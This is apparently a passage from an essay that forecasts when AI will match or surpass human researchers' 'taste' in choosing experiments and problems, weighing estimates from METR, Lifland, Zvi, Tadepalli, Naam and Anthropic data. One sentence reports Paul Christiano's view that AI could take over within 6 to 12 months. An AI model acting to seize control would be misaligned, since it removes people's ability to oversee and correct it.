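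Tests of AI judgement don't narrow down the starting level much. Models have matched experts on some tasks whose results people can check, but many scored close to chance on *TASTE*. Tactical and strategic taste may therefore start at different levels. If tactical taste starts at twice the median and strategic taste at half of it, and both double every year, people lose their edge in choosing the next experiment after one year and in choosing the problem after three.

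The table leaves out AI's effect on its own progress. If automated coding made software improve five times as fast, as *AI 2027* assumed, while training compute kept growing fivefold a year, taste would double about 2.5 times a year and the two-year gap would shrink to about ten months. The gap would shrink further as better taste sped up research, unless new ideas became much harder to find.

### Other dates and slower views

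OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal is not a forecast, and it concerns research ability as a whole rather than taste. In Thomas Kwa's simple model, AI research is 99% automated in about 2032. The model has no separate curve for taste, so it can't be used to estimate how long taste would lag behind other research skills.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed development and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Both men are judging AI's general research ability, and neither gives a separate estimate for taste.

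In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he has become less comfortable endorsing METR's findings, which he at first largely accepted. He points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI could surpass the best AI researchers and still lack the data it needs to surpass experts in other fields. That lack of data could delay superintelligence without giving human AI researchers any extra time.

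Tadepalli's other argument does affect estimates of how long human AI researchers will keep their edge. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute explains little of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks experiment compute is a likely cause. A lab that runs more experiments progresses faster even if its AI's taste stays the same. If AI caused 40% of a doubling in pace, instead of the 80% METR tentatively estimated, other causes would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its old level, and AI would have multiplied that by only 1.25. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected an AI speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so on this reading Anthropic's progress would not have surprised him.

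Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work because they favour neat tasks with clear results. He cites OpenAI's data on the length of internal research tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend would predict. The data measure general ability, not taste specifically, but taste also matters most in messy work with unclear results.

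Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures, while Lifland and colleagues rely heavily on Anthropic. Both could therefore be right about the companies they describe, with a short gap at one lab and a long one at another.

A commenter on LessWrong's *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) expected the Automated Coder somewhat earlier than Lifland did, but expected AI that matches top experts in every field somewhat later. Disagreements like this are easy to miss, because two people can expect general AI at about the same time and still disagree about how long humans will direct machines that do all the coding.

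### Observations that should change an estimate

In a METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Lifland said in his interview that METR's time-horizon tasks had become too easy for the newest models, and that METR struggles to measure how much AI speeds up programmers because few of them will work without it for a study. The following numbers could still be revised up or down.

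- A model that raised the best score on *TASTE* from 60% to the researchers' 77%, on a larger set of proposals, should shorten an estimate of the gap. If new models are still near 60% at the end of 2027, the estimate should get longer.
- In Anthropic's next-step test, models won about 20% of the time against researchers' strong choices. A score near 50% would suggest that models can match people at their best, at least in tactical taste. A year of new models with no clear rise would suggest a longer gap.
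- The agents' two papers on unpublished questions scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Scores of 4 or more on new questions, without human help in choosing the data or experiments, would shorten the estimate. Further rejections of agents that have plenty of compute left would lengthen it.
- Lifland and colleagues' figures for AI's effect on Anthropic's pace are 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the part above 1 kept growing at that rate, the figure would be about 3.4 in May 2027. A result near 3.4 would favour a gap of months, and one still at 1.7 would favour the slower views.
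- OpenAI's AI can complete internal research tasks of a certain length 80% of the time. If that length doubles between October 2026 and April 2027, Naam's objection loses much of its force. If it grows by less than a quarter, the dates in 2027 look much too early for OpenAI.
- Anthropic's automation index stood at 26% in August 2026, with no area fully autonomous. If Claude led more than 90% of the work and still did none of it autonomously a year later, the gap would be long. If full autonomy appeared first in tasks such as choosing which training recipe to scale up, it would be short.
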